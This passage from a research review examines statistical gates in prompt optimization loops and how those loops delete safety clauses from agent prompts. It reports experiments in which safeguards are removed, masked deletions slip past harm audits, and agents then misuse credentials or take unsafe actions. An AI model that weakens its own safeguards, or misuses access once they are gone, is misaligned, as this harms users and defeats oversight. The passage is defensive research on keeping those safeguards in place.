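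If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth cannot rise above 1, whatever rule decides when to stop. If more than 5% of such comparisons reached a wealth of 20 and stopped there, the average would exceed 1, because wealth in the others cannot fall below zero. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality.

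Because PACE can stop early, it is stricter than a McNemar test at the same significance level. The table shows how many wins a candidate needs.

| Losses | McNemar at 5% | PACE, default settings | McNemar with Bonferroni for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1, and the eighth brings it to 25.6. With eight wins and five losses, the shop's rewrite would pass only if all eight wins came first. Otherwise it would end with a wealth of 0.80 and fail. If 16% of tasks are discordant, a set of 40 tasks contains fewer than eight discordant items about 70% of the time, in which case PACE cannot accept anything.

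### PACE in experiments

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K. Another model proposed one prompt edit per round, and the gate accepted or rejected each edit based on the same 40 tasks. ZayxShawn then measured the results on a separate set of 120 tasks and counted an accepted edit as false if accuracy on that set did not rise.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it would bring one large, real gain. In the other, no large gain was available and the models sampled their answers at random.

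| Experiment and model | Greedy: edits accepted per run | Greedy: share false | PACE: edits accepted per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planted gain, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 |
| One planted gain, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
| No large gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| No large gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| No large gain, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

When a real improvement was planted, PACE accepted it in all five runs and accepted nothing else. It needed about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. On the 1.5B model, both methods gained 57 points. On the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy runs varied so much that this difference may be noise.

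An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did just as well, because a gain of 57 or 74 points is easy to detect. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction that lowered the score by 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them and greedy acceptance recovered all 18. In both versions the real gain came from deleting an instruction that lowered the task score, and PACE would also accept the deletion of a safety clause that lowered it.

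When there was no large gain, greedy acceptance kept changing the prompt, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The 3B model lost no accuracy, but none of its accepted edits helped. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline under greedy acceptance in their exploratory runs, but not in their pre-registered study.

PACE's guarantee covers one candidate at a time. If a run tests 100 candidates that are no better than the incumbent, it may accept up to five on average. ZayxShawn does not prove that the guarantee still holds when tasks are reused across rounds, and treats this as an empirical question. The experiments use one family of small models, with five runs per condition for the main planted-gain tests and three for the others.

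### SAGE: a penalty for broken tasks

A candidate can raise the average score while failing tasks that the incumbent solved. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a gate that penalizes these losses. It judges edits to an agent's skill document, a lasting set of instructions on how to work and use tools. Each loss counts as much as ω wins, where ω is at least 1, and an edit must meet three conditions:

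- The number of wins exceeds ω times the number of losses.
- An exact test on the discordant items is significant. Its null hypothesis gives the candidate a win probability of ω/(1 + ω) per item.
- The edit breaks no more than a set share of the tasks that the incumbent solves.

With ω = 1, the second condition is the exact McNemar test. Eight wins and no losses would pass it (p = 0.0039), but five wins and three losses would not (p = 0.36). With ω = 2, eight wins and no losses would still pass (p = 0.039), but seven wins and no losses would not.

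Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with greedy acceptance on five benchmarks and four models, using the same optimizer and budget. They measured the regression rate, the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. SAGE had a lower rate than greedy acceptance in 19 of 20 settings and the same rate in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 42.8% to zero on OfficeQA, a benchmark of office documents, and from 36.5% to zero on a mathematics benchmark.

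SAGE also had the highest final score in every setting, on average 8.7 points above greedy acceptance. Comparing individual tasks accounted for 6.2 of these points, and the significance test added the other 2.5. The reported scores have no confidence intervals, and Wang and colleagues tuned the gate's thresholds on held-out data. They also reused the validation set, so the guarantee again covers only single comparisons.

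The limit on broken tasks could protect a safety clause if the validation set tested that clause. If the shop's metric marked every chat in which an impostor received a refund as failed, deleting the email check would turn solved tasks into failed ones.

### The paired test in AppWorld

The strongest evidence that a significance test can keep safety clauses in a prompt comes from the AppWorld loops in which a script proposed deleting one credential rule per round. So and colleagues ran six of these loops with an exact McNemar gate at the 5% level. No loop ended unprotected, compared with five of six under greedy acceptance. The gate accepted 2 of 42 masked deletions.

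In one loop, the gate accepted an edit that deleted the matching rule in the first round. It then rejected six attempts to delete the owner's name from the notes, which would have left the prompt unprotected. With the final prompts, the weaker Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 0.4% of trap runs, compared with 48% with the prompts from greedy loops.

The gate achieved this by rejecting almost everything. When So and colleagues gave it edits that changed nothing, it accepted about 1%, well below the nominal 5%, because an exact test on a few discordant items is conservative. They also replayed two edits that truly raised task success, using different significance levels for the test.

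| Gate | Masked deletions accepted | Real 7.5-point gain accepted | Real 27.5-point gain accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar at 5% | 4% | 8% | 91% |
| McNemar at 10% | 7% | 23% | 95% |
| McNemar at 20% | 17% | 54% | 98% |
| Greedy | 63% | 96% | 100% |

A loop with a strict gate can still make progress when large improvements are available. In two loops where DeepSeek rewrote the prompt freely to cut costs, the 5% gate accepted four edits, none of which weakened a safeguard. The final prompts solved 63% and 73% of unseen ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original.

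So and colleagues also tried a mixed gate, which applied the McNemar test only to edits that seemed to weaken a safeguard and used greedy acceptance for the rest. All six loops with planted deletions kept all four rules. But when DeepSeek rewrote the prompt freely, the gate accepted two edits that relaxed a check, each with a measured gain of 17.5 points.

### An error budget for the whole run

A gate with a fixed significance level gives every deletion another chance to pass in each round. In simulations, So and colleagues examined how this risk grows if the proposer suggests a deletion every time. They compared the McNemar gate with a betting test and with α-spending, which divides a fixed error budget among the rounds.

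| Gate | Unprotected after 8 rounds | After 64 | After 200 | Real 7.5-point gain accepted | Real 27.5-point gain accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar at 5% | 0.5% | 21% | 79% | 10% | 91% |
| Betting test | 0% | 1% | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| α-spending | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The last two figures for α-spending apply to round 64. In the first round, α-spending would accept the 27.5-point gain 85% of the time, but by round 64 so little of the α budget is left that the optimizer has nearly stopped changing the prompt.

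Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose an error budget for systems that modify themselves. Their method separates the search for changes from the test that confirms them. It assigns each change a share of the run's error budget and accepts the change only if the evidence meets the threshold set by that share. They describe a trade-off between false acceptances, missed improvements and the resources used for testing. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a shrinking budget with a test that allows early stopping, but does not prove that the combination is safe when the proposer can exploit the remaining room for error.

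*Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) reports a simulation of 3,000 research programs. In each program, an agent proposed about ten financial strategies, none with a real advantage. Repeated tests at the 5% level promoted at least one worthless strategy in 93% of programs. A separate betting test for each strategy reduced this to 18.4%, and a single budget shared by all the strategies reduced it to 1.8%. The agent chose strategies for their strong past results, but only data that arrived after the choice counted as evidence, a condition that a prompt optimizer does not meet if it reuses its tasks.

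Controlling the false discovery rate instead could let more improvements through. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) explains that many methods for a stream of p-values assume independent tests, which is unrealistic when each edit builds on earlier results. Some methods based on e-values, a type of evidence that includes PACE's wealth, work under any dependence between tests, as long as each e-value is valid by itself. In the paper's experiments, its own gate, TRUST, which controls errors across rounds, reached higher final scores than PACE and the method of Wu and colleagues. ZayxShawn had less success with a version that controls the false discovery rate. At a level of 1% it missed the planted gain entirely, and with 20 tasks it captured only 41 of the 57 points.

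### Improvements lost to strict gates

In their pre-registered study, Hu and Tang measured how much a McNemar gate at the 5% level reduces the gain over whole runs. The table shows the real gain on held-out tasks, in points.

| Model and task | Greedy, 16 tasks | McNemar, 16 tasks | Greedy, 64 tasks | McNemar, 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 18.5 | 14.6 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 13.6 |
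| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.1 | 2.7 |

With 16 tasks, the McNemar gate accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs. On TREC, where the first rewrites bring large real gains, it missed gains of 7.4 points with the 1.5B model and 12.3 with the 7B model. On Banking77, where few rewrites help, it lost nothing by keeping the original prompt. With 64 tasks, it accepted 28 rewrites, of which five lowered held-out accuracy, while greedy acceptance accepted 111, including 34 harmful ones.

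These results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose stricter gate improved the final score in every setting. The two studies used different models, tasks and optimizers, so it is unclear which difference matters. A difference in the share of harmful proposals could plausibly explain the conflict. Hu and Tang used pilot runs to find the most valuable significance level for single decisions, which was 20% to 50% on TREC and 1% on Banking77. The customary 5% was therefore too strict for TREC and too lenient for Banking77.

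A strict gate helps more in isolated decisions on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, held-out accuracy rose by an average of 0.06 points per McNemar decision and 0.02 per PACE decision, but fell on average with greedy decisions. With 128 tasks, all three gates raised it by an average of 0.4 to 0.5 points per decision.

### "No significant drop" without the clause

The gates in these experiments require evidence for a change, so an existing safety clause stays unless deleting it appears to raise the score. A developer can easily reverse this burden of proof by deleting the clause unless the score drops significantly without it. A small test will usually miss a real drop. With 50 tasks and 16% of them discordant, the exact McNemar test would detect a true 5-point drop only about 12% of the time.

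Task score also leaves out the harm that the clause prevents. Tests should measure whether harm becomes more common without the clause, and they need to be large if the harm is rare. According to So and colleagues, it takes about 200 paired runs to have an 80% chance of catching new harm that occurs in 0.8% of trap tasks. Telling a harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% takes about 700 runs per prompt. If 30 independent trap tasks show no new harm, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

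A safer test takes as its null hypothesis that deleting the clause raises the harm rate by at least a chosen margin, and it allows the deletion only if the data rule this out. At the 5% level, ruling out a 5-point increase takes at least 59 independent trap tasks without new harm, and ruling out a 1-point increase takes at least 299. When So and colleagues tested a gate that combined such a limit, set at 10 points, with the McNemar test, it accepted none of the deletions on single edits in AppWorld. Such a test still cannot reveal a masked deletion.

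Once a clause is gone, the prompt without it also becomes the baseline, so a candidate that restores the email check must show a significant gain on tasks where the check doesn't raise the score. A strict test then blocks the restoration as reliably as it would have blocked the deletion. To avoid this, the developer can compare each new prompt with the original and require evidence to justify the removal of every missing safety clause, however many rounds ago it disappeared.

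## When deleting a clause truly raises the score

Held-out tasks, corrected estimates and significance tests help a developer tell whether a measured gain is real. But some safety clauses do lower the task score, so deleting them produces a real gain. These methods will confirm that gain and make the deletion more likely.

### What safety clauses cost

How much a safety prompt hurts an agent's performance seems to depend on the model. In *LPS-BENCH*, a benchmark of risky computer tasks, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of common attacks to an agent's system prompt. They then gave the agent 56 harmless tasks to see whether the added text interfered.

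| Model | Solved without the safety text | Solved with it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 21.4% | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57.1% | 51.8% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.6% | 44.6% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.7% | 64.3% | +3.6 |

One task is worth 1.8 points, so even the largest drop is a net loss of five tasks, which noise could explain. On 20 tasks from another benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.028 to +0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. This time the smaller Qwen model improved slightly and the larger one got slightly worse.

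Refusal rules have a more predictable cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under 72 system prompts. They used signal detection theory, which describes a model's refusals with two numbers. Discriminability, d′, measures how well the refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the model is to refuse anything. Together they determine both refusal rates:

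share of unsafe requests refused = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of safe requests refused = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.55 under prompts that put answering first and 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first. The shift was in the same direction for all 13 models. Differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent. With d′ at 2.4, roughly the average, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. If the validation set contains only safe requests, this change produces a real loss of 2.7 points and no measured benefit.

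Clearer wording did not avoid this trade-off. When Gupta and Tanwisuth replaced vague instructions with explicit ones that also covered uncertain cases, the models refused more, but d′ did not change significantly. They tested single requests, not agents at work. A small model labeled the responses, and it agreed with a human rater on only 69% of the 105 that were checked.

A developer has to weigh these drawbacks against the harm a clause prevents, and the amount of harm prevented also varies. In *SafePro* (2026), a safety prompt lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour by 5% to 10% for three models on 100 professional tasks, though the rate remained high. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that explicit warnings made most models safer, but the improvement was much smaller for some models and some kinds of risk.

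Checks that take up an agent's time can also lower its score. When DeepSeek rewrote the AppWorld prompt to make the agent cheaper to run, the gates accepted ten edits to safety text. When So and colleagues reran these edits on unseen ordinary tasks, scores rose by an average of 7.5 points (95% interval 0.7 to 16.3). Seven of the ten relaxed a check, usually the account check after login. Some also reorganized the login steps, so relaxing the check may explain only part of the gain. When the weakened rules from the final prompts were the only safeguard, 19 points more harm got through than with the original rules.

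### Four safeguards and three steps

To study costs they could control, So and colleagues built OpsSim, a simulated operations service. Tickets ask an agent to clear out old cache or lock entries. In trap tickets, the notes suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The starting prompt has four safeguards:

- Touch only entries within the ticket's scope.
- Ask the owner before deleting anything.
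- Use administrator rights only after a permission error, and only on one specific entry.
- Do a dry run before any deletion that uses a wildcard, a pattern that can match many entries.

The agent has a fixed number of steps per ticket, and some safeguards use steps. With four steps, the full set of safeguards did not lower DeepSeek's solve rate in the initial measurements. With three, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100% without them. The other four models in these loops solved at most half of the tickets with the safeguards and all of the tickets without them.

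For DeepSeek, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, asking the owner was the only safeguard that kept harm at or below 5% of trap tickets by itself. A script again proposed deleting one safeguard per round, and the gate used the exact McNemar test at the 5% level. Across the three models, the gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete the instruction to ask the owner. Four of six runs ended unprotected with DeepSeek, three of six with Luna and all six with Sol.

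The same gate had protected all six AppWorld loops, where the credential rules had little or no measurable effect on the score. Across all the loops, it accepted 9 of the 292 deletions whose expected gain was too small to be significant and 46 of the 92 whose expected gain was large enough. It worked as designed in both cases, since it is meant to accept real gains.

### Why more tasks make deletion easier

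Greedy acceptance lets a deletion through with a probability of about Φ(z), where z = g√n/σ is the true gain g on n tasks, in units of its standard error. For a significance test at the 5% level, the probability is about

Φ(z − 1.645)

The test therefore accepts a deletion more than half the time once the clause lowers the true score by more than 1.645σ/√n. Adding tasks reduces this threshold, so clauses that lower the score by smaller amounts also become likely to be deleted.

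So and colleagues tested this with the four-step version of OpsSim, where the safeguards had not lowered the score. They made the confirmation rule lower it by having the owner never reply on a fixed share of ordinary tickets. Deleting the rule then solved those tickets and lost none of the others. With no losses, the exact McNemar test accepts a deletion only if it has at least five wins, so the chance of acceptance is roughly the chance that a batch contains at least five such tickets. The table compares this calculation with the results of the loops, which ran for eight rounds each.

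| Real cost of the rule (points) | Tasks per decision | Calculated chance that one proposal to delete it passes | Loops that ended unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 40 | 1% | 0 of 6 |
| 3.3 | 120 | 36% | 5 of 6 |
| 8.3 | 40 | 24% | 1 of 6 |
| 8.3 | 120 | 97% | 5 of 6 |
| 15 | 20 | 17% | 0 of 6 |
| 15 | 40 | 74% | 6 of 6 |

When deleting the safety clause truly raised the score by 15 points, all six loops with 20 tasks per decision stayed protected, and all six with 40 tasks lost their protection (p = 0.001). This matched the pattern So and colleagues had predicted before the runs. In their simulation, a loop became more likely than not to end unprotected when deletion raised the score by about 20 points with 20 tasks per decision, 9 points with 40 tasks, and 3 points with 120.

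The 120-task results are less certain. The pool had only 60 ordinary tickets, so many appeared more than once in a batch, and the test counted each repeat as new evidence. Counting each ticket once would have reversed four of the ten accepted deletions.

Using fewer tasks is a poor way to protect a clause. Based on the simulation, we would expect about two of the six 20-task loops to end unprotected, so the result of zero was somewhat lucky. More rounds would also create more chances to lose the clause. A small test also misses most real improvements to the rest of the prompt.

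In the shop example, suppose the email check lowers the true score by 2 points and never helps solve a task. A McNemar gate would accept its deletion about 5% of the time with 100 simulated chats and about 97% of the time with 500. A developer who enlarges the validation set to avoid choosing prompts that won by luck would therefore almost certainly lose the check.

### Masked deletions and the power of a harm audit

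Measuring harm as well as task success works poorly for masked deletions, in which another safeguard still blocks the harm.

So and colleagues count a deletion as masked if the prompt's harm rate on trap tasks is at most 5% both before and after it. New harm can then appear in at most 5% of traps. An audit of k independent traps, each run with the old and new prompts, notices it with a probability of at most

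1 − 0.95^k

A batch of 40 tasks contained about four traps, which gives at most a 19% chance of detecting new harm. The masked deletions in AppWorld caused new harm in only about 1.6% of traps, so auditing four traps would have about a 6% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 100 traps.

In the AppWorld loops, a gate that checked every trap in its batch detected new harm in 14 of 18 deletions that left the prompt unprotected, but in only 2 of 29 masked deletions. Making half of the OpsSim tickets traps did not help with masked deletions either. With three steps per ticket, the gate accepted all 17 masked deletions and detected no new harm in their batches.

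A masked deletion reduces the prompt's margin, which So and colleagues define as the smallest number of further deletions that would leave the prompt unprotected. The original AppWorld prompt has a margin of two. A prompt with a margin of one can look equally safe in an audit, although a single further deletion can leave it unprotected. The problem is worse when deleting a clause truly raises the score, because the gate detects the gain from each deletion but not the loss of margin.

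A large audit does work when safeguards do not overlap. In another version of OpsSim, exactly one safeguard blocked each kind of trap. An audit of 120 harm runs per new prompt rejected all 23 deletions that greedy acceptance would have let through. Checking only the few traps in each batch still left five of six loops unprotected, because a batch often contained no trap of the relevant kind.

### Lost redundancy under another model

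A company may keep an optimized prompt when it switches to a cheaper model. To test the effect of switching models, So and colleagues ran the final prompts from the AppWorld loops on models other than DeepSeek.

One optimization loop accepted three deletions in a row even though it had checked every trap in its batches. The only rule left was to use a credential if it matches the requester's own. With this prompt, DeepSeek misused credentials in 2.5% of trap runs, while the weaker Qwen3-30B misused them in 57.5%.

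The comparison across loops is fairer if it includes only the prompts that still protected DeepSeek. With these prompts, Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 30% of trap runs when the loop had no significance test and in 0.4% when it used McNemar's test. The gap was 16 points for Qwen3-8B. For two stronger models, Luna and Sol, it was 2.5 points, with an interval that included zero.

Lost redundancy therefore mattered mainly when the new model was weaker. Qwen3-30B's misuse of credentials depended on which rules remained. The model rarely finishes an AppWorld task, and it used up its step limit in most runs under every prompt, but it misused no credentials under the original prompt, so getting stuck was not enough to cause misuse. Without the owner's name on each note, it misused credentials in 89 of 200 runs.

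These tests show what can happen after a change of model, not how often companies make one without testing the prompt again.

### Taking safety text out of the competition

If a clause really does lower the task score, a gate that compares task scores will eventually accept its deletion, so the decision to keep it has to depend on something other than that score. The simplest option is to freeze the safety text. The optimizer may rewrite the rest of the prompt, but the software restores the protected sentences before scoring each candidate.

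So and colleagues used freezing in four AppWorld loops in which DeepSeek rewrote the prompt freely to cut costs. The final prompts solved 72.5% of unseen ordinary tasks, compared with 60% for three greedy loops without freezing and 40% for the original prompt. They led to no misuse with DeepSeek and to misuse in 1.9% of trap runs with Qwen3-30B. Freezing still allowed large gains here because the proposer could improve other parts of the prompt.

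A developer can also let the optimizer edit safety text but test the result for harm separately. A stricter version, which So and colleagues call the margin-aware gate, removes each remaining safeguard in turn and runs the rest of the prompt on 30 trap tasks. It accepts a deletion only if the task score rises and harm stays at or below 5% for every reduced prompt. The gate can detect a masked deletion because it tests what would happen if one more safeguard failed.

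The table compares these rules in the loops with planted deletions. The OpsSim columns are for the three-step version, in which the safeguards lower the score.

| Gate | AppWorld: unprotected | AppWorld: misuse with Qwen3-30B | AppWorld: ordinary tasks solved | OpsSim: unprotected | OpsSim: ordinary tickets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 48% | 36% | 5 of 6 | 100% |
| McNemar at 5% | 0 of 6 | 0.4% | 39% | 4 of 6 | 100% |
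| Greedy, harm check on the batch's traps | 1 of 6 | 40% | 41% | 4 of 6 | 99% |
| Greedy, audit of 120 harm runs | 0 of 6 | 21% | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| Greedy, each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 4% | 37% | 0 of 6 | 65% |
| Greedy, confirmation rule frozen | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0 of 6 | 95% |

The original prompts solved 40% of the AppWorld tasks and 27% of the OpsSim tickets. In OpsSim, freezing the confirmation rule lost 5 points and kept only that safeguard, the one that mattered for DeepSeek. The margin-aware gate, which tests each removal, kept three safeguards but lost 35 points. However, a developer can freeze the right clause only after finding out which one is decisive, and the prompt then depends on that clause alone.

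In AppWorld, the margin-aware gate kept more safeguards than the 120-run audit in all six matched loops, with similar numbers of harm runs. But with 30 trap tasks, the gate wrongly passes a reduced prompt about 18% of the time when the prompt's true harm rate is 10%. It also tests whole rules, not their wording, and it let the matching rule become weaker in all three loops with free rewriting.

The gate that combined the McNemar test with a 10-point limit on new harm accepted no deletions in AppWorld, but it left two of six OpsSim loops unprotected. In OpsSim, it measured harm over the whole batch of 40 tasks, only about four of which were traps. Harm could therefore have risen on nearly all the traps without exceeding the limit.

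### Adding safety to the metric

A developer can also include safety in the score. Databricks' *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)*, the documentation for a commercial tool that runs GEPA, gives an example in which a safety scorer is the only metric, so the optimizer could choose a prompt that refuses too much. A metric that combined safety with task success would have to specify how much task success outweighs one harmful act.

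So and colleagues examined such a penalty by recalculating the decisions from their loops, subtracting λ times the increase in harm from the gain in task success. In AppWorld, greedy acceptance without a penalty would have accepted 42% of the deletions that left the prompt unprotected. Setting λ to 5 reduced this to 19%. But the share of masked deletions accepted fell only from 57% to 56%, however large the penalty was, because the penalty applies only to harm that occurs in the batch.

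Fixed weights also make it hard to keep harm below a chosen limit. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, let the developer set a separate limit τᵢ for each kind of cost, such as excess tool use or violations of a safety policy. Their optimizer ranks prompts by

R − Σ λᵢ(Cᵢ − τᵢ)

where R is task quality and Cᵢ the measured cost. If the leading prompts exceed a limit, the optimizer raises the corresponding weight λᵢ for the next round, and if they stay below it, the weight falls. Each limit can have its own test tasks, so a safety limit can use traps while R uses ordinary tasks.

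Dong and colleagues tested this on six combinations of customer-service domain and model. In every combination, at least one of the two versions of their method met all the limits. Methods that used fixed weights or searched for the best trade-offs without limits met them all in at most one combination. However, meeting a limit on test tasks does not guarantee a low true harm rate. If the optimizer chooses a prompt partly for its low measured harm, that measurement is also subject to the winner's curse, so harm needs to be measured again on fresh traps.

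### Two simple requirement gates

Han and Kim tried to protect the format, citation, abstention and length rules in their question-answering prompts with two simple gates. They decided in advance that a gate would count as successful if it cut new violations by at least half and lowered accuracy by at most one point. Neither gate met this criterion on either set of questions.

The selection gate took the top three prompts from each run and rejected any that broke a requirement more often, on balance, than the starting prompt. On HotpotQA it rejected every optimized prompt in all nine runs, so accuracy fell back to 19%, compared with 41% to 54% without the gate. On SQuAD 2.0 it kept an optimized prompt in five of nine runs.

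Most of the violations on HotpotQA came from the 200-token limit, so the gate rejected many prompts for a fault that a longer limit would have fixed. The gate was also too strict for noisy data. In three runs, even the starting prompt failed when Han and Kim rescored it, because one or two answers had changed.

The in-loop gate gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement and sent the proposer the reason. With GEPA, the share of HotpotQA responses in exactly the required format rose from 19% to 74%, but accuracy fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, accuracy fell by 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six runs with this gate. That prompt broke the format rule in more than 90% of responses, so it scored close to zero, but Han and Kim did not find out why no rewrite replaced it.

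They describe both gates as minimal designs whose failure is weak evidence about optimizers built to respect constraints. But the results show that a zero-tolerance rule needs a starting prompt that passes it and enough tasks to distinguish a violation from noise.

### Frozen text and changed behaviour

The main objection to freezing safety text is that other text can still change what the model does. One of the four AppWorld prompts with frozen rules gained a tip not to spend steps on "extra profile/account checks" unless an error occurred, even though the account check was still in the prompt word for word. GEPA's rewritten note templates had a similar effect when they included instructions to use the stored credentials.

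Added text can do this even when it has nothing to do with safety. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested skills (reusable instructions for common tasks) with five models on three benchmarks. The skills improved performance on harmless requests but also led agents to take more unsafe actions on harmful ones. This happened both with skills written by experts and with skills distilled from agents' earlier work.

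So and colleagues suggest locking every instruction about credentials, accounts or identity, rather than just one section. That would have blocked the tip about account checks but would not stop a general instruction to work faster. Prompts with locked text therefore still need testing on trap tasks, with every model that will use them.

### When a clause should go

Some clauses have no measurable benefit with a particular model. So and colleagues removed the rule to ask for confirmation from the prompt of a simulated retail assistant, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes it made. Removing the rule on identity checks also made little difference, because the software enforced those checks itself. In a privacy simulation, the agent without any safeguard leaked nothing in 72 runs. If such a clause also lowers the task score, keeping it has no visible benefit to offset the loss.

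The model's default behavior may be masking the harm from the deletion. A clause that is useless with DeepSeek may matter with a model that doesn't ask by default. A developer who deletes the clause can record the deletion and test for the harm again whenever the model changes.

Refusal rules can cause harm of their own by denying people legitimate help. Since the prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested mostly changed how readily models refuse, a stricter rule will usually turn away more safe requests along with the unsafe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious each error is. Deleting a clause is justified on these terms only if

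g · B > p · h · L

where g is the real gain in task success, B the value of one more solved task, p the share of cases in which harm could occur, h the increase in the harm rate in those cases, and L the loss from one harmful act.

Suppose the shop's email check makes 20 of every 1,000 chats fail, and each failure costs $3 in staff time. The check then costs $60 per 1,000 chats. If one chat in 1,000 comes from an impostor who would otherwise collect an $80 refund, the check prevents an $80 loss and is worth keeping. If only one in 2,000 does, it prevents an average loss of $40 per 1,000 chats, and deletion looks better. But impostors may become more common once they learn the check is gone, and the shop's accounts may not include the loss to the customer whose refund is stolen.

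It may be possible to keep the clause without lowering the score. In OpsSim, one extra step per ticket was usually enough to stop all four safeguards from lowering the score, although the confirmation rule lowered it again in at least two of twelve later loops. The shop could stop counting the request for an email address towards the six-message limit, or it could move the address check into the refund software, where no prompt optimizer can delete it.
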